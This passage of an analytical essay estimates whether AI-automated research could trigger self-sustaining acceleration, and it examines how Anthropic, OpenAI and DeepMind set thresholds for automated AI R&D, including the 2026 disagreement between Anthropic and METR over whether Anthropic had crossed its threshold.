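Economists have more data on hardening. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine that AI has fully automated AI research and that computing power is fixed. At first there is room to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and after two papers AI becomes efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doublings require:

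| Papers needed for each doubling | Months taken |
|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 |

Research gets harder in all three cases, but progress still accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last. Growth in the final row is hyperbolic, with doubling times that add up to eight months.

Eth and Davidson summarise this with the return to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the cumulative research behind it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one. This is a special case of Burtsev's condition, because *χa* / *h* equals *r* if all gains reach the successor and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers.

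The size of *r* matters, as well as whether it is above or below one, because each doubling of software efficiency takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first took a month, software would still become about 30 times as efficient within a year before progress slowed substantially. With *r* = 3, each doubling would take only 63% as long as the last.

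Researchers can estimate *r* from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Most of the following estimates come from Epoch AI via Eth and Davidson. The estimate for language models is from Ho and Whitfill, as reported in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
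|---|---:|---:|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | – |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |

Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* in AI software is between 1 and 4, partly because they think efficiency figures miss improvements made after training and new capabilities. The evidence leans towards *r* being above 1, and the figure for language models is the most relevant. But computing power also grew quickly over the years these estimates cover. If some of the progress came from more experiments rather than more researchers, *r* would be lower with computing power held fixed.

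### From returns to a reproduction number

AI has not fully automated its own research, so a calculation for today also has to include how much better AI raises research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three terms and call acceleration self-sustaining if the product exceeds one:

return to research effort × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

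For the first term, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for improvement to sustain itself. They estimate that this requires each point to increase research effort by about 15%.

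They estimate the actual increase at 9% per point. They assume that AI had no effect on productivity when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and made Anthropic's staff four times as productive 16 ECI points later, which is a factor of 4<sup>1/16</sup> = 1.09 per point. The product of the three terms, in effect a reproduction number, is then about 0.56.

Whether this is really below one depends heavily on the first term. Cunningham and colleagues also cite other estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The table recalculates the product for several of them, leaving everything else the same:

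| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research effort | Reproduction number |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 |

With a fourfold gain in productivity, the tenfold estimate would put the number above one. But that gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues themselves think. With Redwood Research's guess of 1.55, even the tenfold estimate gives 0.37. The evidence therefore better supports a number below one for the period up to spring 2026.

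Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each ECI point to increase as models improve. Later polls at Anthropic don't clearly show this. Staff estimates of their productivity gain tripled between April and October, while the company's version of the index rose by about 14 points if it continued at the pace METR measured. If its points are comparable to Epoch AI's, the product is still about 0.5. These polls are too informal to rule out an increase.

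Even if the number is above one, it may not stay there, because AI may help with only some parts of training, such as the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, further work can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends when the parts that AI can't improve start to hold back the rest.

### More AI researchers and better ones

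A single measure of research effort treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one good one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, improvement is therefore self-sustaining only if efficiency improves fast enough to supply more AI labour from the same chips and capability improves fast enough for AI to take over the remaining human tasks.

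Improvement can't sustain itself through gains in efficiency or capability alone. Efficiency gains let the company run more AI researchers, but their work is still held up by the tasks that only people can do. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over a growing number of tasks.

The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. In Tadepalli's central estimates, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and staff 2.4-fold, which are rates of 0.92 and 0.86 on a natural logarithmic scale. The return is therefore 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, barely above one. If research effort has instead tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return is 0.92 / 1.10 = 0.84.

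For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days from 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The human share then shrinks at a rate of 1.16 a year. How much this helps depends on *m*, the ease with which extra progress on some research tasks can make up for slow progress on others. The return is

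1.16 / ((1 − *m*) × 0.86)

With *m* = 0.61, this is about 3.5, and it stays above one even if each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. But the capability condition is less certain to hold than the figure of 3.5 suggests, because METR chose its tasks to test models, not to represent everything researchers do, and a task such as choosing a research direction can be hard without taking long.

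Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more useful result is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

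### The dispute over compute for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no more chips to test their ideas on, progress might hardly speed up. Whether this would happen depends on *c*, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. Extra labour can largely replace experiments if *c* is above one, but not if it is below one.

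The table shows how research effort would grow if labour increased and computing power stayed fixed, assuming that both matter equally at the start:

| *c* | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Maximum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift is based on the assumption in the middle row. In the top row, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers are added. Progress could then accelerate by itself only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

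Whitfill and Wu estimated *c* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a *c* of 2.58, so computing power and labor look like good substitutes. But frontier models also grew, and when Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could afford, *c* was −0.10, which is effectively zero.

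The same spending can support both conclusions. For example, a hypothetical company might spend a growing share of its budget on computing while wages stay the same and computing power becomes 10 times cheaper. If a frontier experiment also comes to need 100 times as much computing power, each experiment costs 10 times more. The company is then buying more of something that has become cheaper if the relevant input is computing power, but if the relevant input is experiments, it is spending more on something that has become more expensive, presumably because labour can't replace it.

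The data are too limited to show which description is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. That amounts to assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

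The underlying disagreement is about whether useful experiments need more computing power as frontier models grow. Eth and Davidson think laboratories could often avoid this increase. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power, and more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early, and concentrate on methods that need little training. However, Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers may learn little about much more capable systems from small experiments.

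Evidence from individual discoveries is mixed. The Muon optimizer carried over from the nanoGPT speedrun to large models, but one of ASI-Arch's designs lost its advantage at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues in which algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements may therefore help only as computing power grows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence on compute mixed, and concludes that productivity gains are probably approaching the threshold but have not yet reached it.

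In reality, computing power isn't fixed, because better models bring in revenue that buys more chips, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this financial loop adds to the research loop and could in principle sustain acceleration on its own. The financial loop would run more slowly, since companies have to build data centres and power supplies, but acceleration could still last even if the research loop's number is below one.

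### Data that would estimate each term

Most of the missing data is inside AI companies. The following list combines requests from Cunningham and colleagues with the quantities in Burtsev's model:

| Quantity | Data that would help |
|---|---|
| Recursive gain | Output of research teams that a company randomly assigns to weaker or stronger models |
| Closure | How much of the gain from each AI-made improvement remains in the next full-scale model |
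| Hardening | Yearly algorithmic progress, along with spending on staff, experiments and agents |
| Delay | Time from an improvement to its use in a model that researchers work with |
| Substitution between compute and labour (*c*) | Progress of teams with randomly chosen staff numbers and computing budgets |
| Substitution between research tasks (*m*) | How far overall progress rises when AI speeds up only some tasks |
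| Transfer between laboratories | When one laboratory's methods appear at another, and how much they help there |

Estimates of how quickly research gets harder need to include the work of agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An analyst who counted only staff would credit them with the agents' results and overestimate the returns to research.

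Randomly assigning computing budgets would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Asking about a larger increase would be more informative. If labour and computing power matter equally, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% when *c* is 0.5 and by 46% when it is 2, a difference that few managers could judge. Ten times the researchers would multiply effort by 1.8 when *c* is 0.5 and by 4.3 when it is 2.

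## Setting a threshold and judging when it is crossed

AI companies can't wait for all of this data before deciding how to respond to faster progress. Some have written thresholds that commit them to tightening security and oversight if AI's part in research reaches a stated level. These thresholds work only if people who disagree about AI can agree on whether a company has crossed one. In 2026, even people looking at the same private data found it hard to agree on that.

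### The rules companies have written

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary framework that took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in early December. Its threshold for automated AI R&D can be met in two ways. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", a test with two parts:

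- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help, where "extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, computing power or general productivity, so that if the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

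The last condition resembles a reproduction number above one, but Anthropic asks only for a judgment of what seems likely, not an estimate.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold rather than 18-fold, because the second year's growth multiplies the first's. This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, which Cotra estimates would have to rise about tenfold.

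Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research projects and what it calls "eyes on everything". Under this plan, it would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, and include that a developer should be able to argue strongly that no insider, including its chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

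OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it either amounts to a superhuman research scientist or produces a generational improvement, like the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets one level at AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates, and another at AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

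OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up since 2024 is the easiest of these to check, though people could argue about what counts as a generation. DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so two people with the same data could disagree about whether its threshold had been crossed.

### One threshold through 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. The argument relied on a survey of 16 employees. Even a unanimous answer from 16 people is weak evidence about a whole company. If 17% of staff disagreed, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 5% of the time.

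METR reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the flaws in the survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

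Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI R&D among the changes since February. A company may have good reasons to update a threshold, but verdicts under the old and new wording can't be compared directly. Judging the same evidence under both versions in one report would solve this.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had other causes, though it thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic added in the private version that its central estimate was just below 2 and was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

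METR had access to the private version. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the "early warning threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

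Anthropic's best estimate was below 2, and it had reasons to think the true figure was lower still, so "not yet" was a fair statement of its view. METR argued that a leading indicator of 1.97 is too close to 2 to rule out a crossing. Both can be right, but METR has the better case about what the public needed to know, because few people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would have guessed that the indicator was at 1.97 or that Anthropic itself thought 2 was plausible.

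Crossing the threshold is also consistent with the agreement that catastrophic risk was low. The threshold is meant as a warning that progress is likely to get even faster. A model that helps double the pace of research may still be unable to cause a catastrophe, but it leaves the company less time to prepare for the models that follow.

Anthropic's judgment changed between filings for its stock-market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on that version, Anthropic was also considering changing its policy to keep people in control of developing frontier models. After METR published its findings on 5 November, Cotra argued that Anthropic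 had already crossed the threshold, because the pace of progress had roughly doubled and AI was probably the main reason that pace was continuing.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the pace of progress across a series of models can meet the threshold without any single model meeting it. But Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's list of redacted evidence includes forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the basis for the decision.

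### Which baseline

METR's estimate of 1.9 is the ratio of Anthropic's pace since October 2025, about 29 index points a year, to its pace over the previous 19 months, about 15 points a year. Both comparisons in Anthropic's rule could be harder to meet than this one.

The fastest rate sustained without AI may be higher than the average. If three generations of models within those 19 months had improved at 20 points a year, the threshold would be 40 points a year, and 29 points a year would be only 1.45 times the baseline.

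Anthropic might also have progressed faster than its old rate without AI, because it has hired more people since. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, which is METR's rough guess, the current pace is only about 1.6 times what Anthropic could expect without AI. For that ratio to reach 2 with AI's share still at 80%, total progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before.

Cotra's conclusion is therefore reasonable if the baseline is the past trend and "about twice" is close enough. It is harder to defend if the baseline is what Anthropic would now achieve without AI. It is unclear from the policy's wording, "the rate we'd expect", whether the expectation should include new hires.

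A company should also record its baseline rate of progress as a number while it still has data from before AI contributed much. Otherwise, each year of AI-assisted progress makes it harder to tell what normal progress was. If the company kept updating the baseline with recent data, the baseline would gradually include the acceleration that the company is trying to detect.

### Best estimate or upper bound

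Suppose a company has agreed on the baseline and measures a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as METR did. Its threshold is a doubling. Whether it has crossed depends on which part of the result the rule uses:

| The company has crossed if ... | Result | Crossed? |
|---|---:|---|
| the best estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | No |
| the upper end of the interval is at least 2 | 2.8 | Yes |
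| the lower end of the interval is at least 2 | 1.5 | No |
| there is at least a 25% chance of a doubling | 40% | Yes |
| there is at least a 50% chance of a doubling | 40% | No |

The 40% figure comes from reading the interval as a probability distribution. If that distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with half the probability above 1.9 and 2.5% above 2.8, then about 40% lies above 2.

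The choice of rule also affects a company's incentive to measure precisely. If the company must act only when the lower end of the interval reaches 2, imprecise data helps it avoid acting, because widening the interval moves that end down. If it must act when the upper end reaches 2, imprecise data causes false alarms. For example, an estimate of 1.2 with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4 would count as a crossing. The company could avoid that by measuring more precisely, which a safety rule should encourage.

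A rule based on probability can take account of how much each kind of mistake would cost. The company should act if

chance of a doubling > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real crossing. If a miss is three times as bad, the company should act at 25%. At 40%, it should act as long as a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad. Extra logging and security work cost money, but a company that misses a crossing may find its protections a generation behind its models, so a trigger well below 50% seems sensible.

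Anthropic's policy doesn't specify a probability for either part of its threshold. The company has to "observe or expect" a doubling, which suggests a best estimate, but AI's role in causing it only has to be "plausible". If the policy had stated a percentage for each part, Anthropic and METR could have compared estimates instead of arguing about whether "plausible" counts.

### How early the warning must come

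Security projects take time, and measurements arrive late. The value at which a company needs to start work is roughly

trigger = level to be ready for − monthly rise × (reporting delay + preparation time)

In a made-up example, the speed-up rises by 0.1 a month, results arrive three months late and the protections take six months to build. To have them ready when the speed-up reaches 2, the company must start building them when its measurements show 2 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.1. With an interval as wide as METR's, a result of 1.1 would be hard to tell from no acceleration.

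Averaging over a year adds to the delay. If progress runs at 1.5 times the old rate for six months and 2.3 times for the next six, the average for the year is 1.9. A company that looked only at the yearly figure would conclude that it was still below the threshold six months after crossing it.

Measuring internal models helps because staff use them before the public does. A rule based on released models is easier for outsiders to check, but in the example, it would miss a further rise of 0.5 during the five-month wait for release. A company could use internal models to decide when to act, then publish the calculation for each model after its release.

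If measurements can't give enough warning, the rule has to use forecasts, as Anthropic's does. But forecasts can be badly wrong. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. As a safeguard, a company could give an outside evaluator its forecast for each model before training starts. After a few models, the evaluator would know how far to trust the next forecast.

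Anthropic also suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier thresholds that trigger less demanding measures. For example, a company could begin full logging at an estimated speed-up of 1.3 and keep the most expensive security work for a higher level. An error in the estimate would then matter less, because a false alarm at the first level would trigger only full logging.

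### Who decides

Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met its threshold. Once it has, its plan includes a review of its risk reports by at least one expert, candid and disinterested outside party. The value of such a review depends on the reviewer's access and freedom to publish, and METR has worked under different terms this year.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did neither, and its feedback didn't change the conclusions. METR had much more access for the assessment of acceleration, and it secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk.

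Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. But a company and its evaluator could agree on the baseline, the formula and the required probability before the evaluator sees any data. The evaluator could then publish the probability and the verdict without releasing the data. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but they would know exactly what question it had answered.

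Most public information about AI R&D automation depends on what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report adds that the early transparency laws for frontier AI don't focus on signs of this automation.

### When new data may not settle the argument

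The CSET report came out of a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would plateau much earlier. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not resolve the dispute, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI R&D works.

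If AI took over 90% of research tasks and progress hardly sped up, someone who expects a plateau would conclude that the remaining tasks, or the supply of computing power, were limiting progress. Someone who expects acceleration would reply that Amdahl's law predicts this result until AI takes over the last few tasks. Both explanations fit the data, but the first implies that progress will stay slow over the following year, and the second implies that it will accelerate.

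Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that METR's results are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI R&D soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He breaks the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, but he has changed his mind only slightly about the second. He thinks a doubling from extra labour rules out the claim that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, though the shortage could still become a problem later. The third step depends on what caused the acceleration. Anyone who doubts that AI caused it needs another explanation, such as improvements having become easier to find, which would also make the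 feedback stronger.

The data narrowed the dispute by counting against the strongest version of the view that computing power is a bottleneck. The next results would narrow it further if both sides wrote down their predictions beforehand. People who expect a compute bottleneck could name the speed-up at which they think progress will stall if experiment compute stays on its old trend. Those who named 2.5 would have to revise their view if the speed-up passed 3 without slowing. People who expect acceleration could name the date by which the speed-up should have passed 3.
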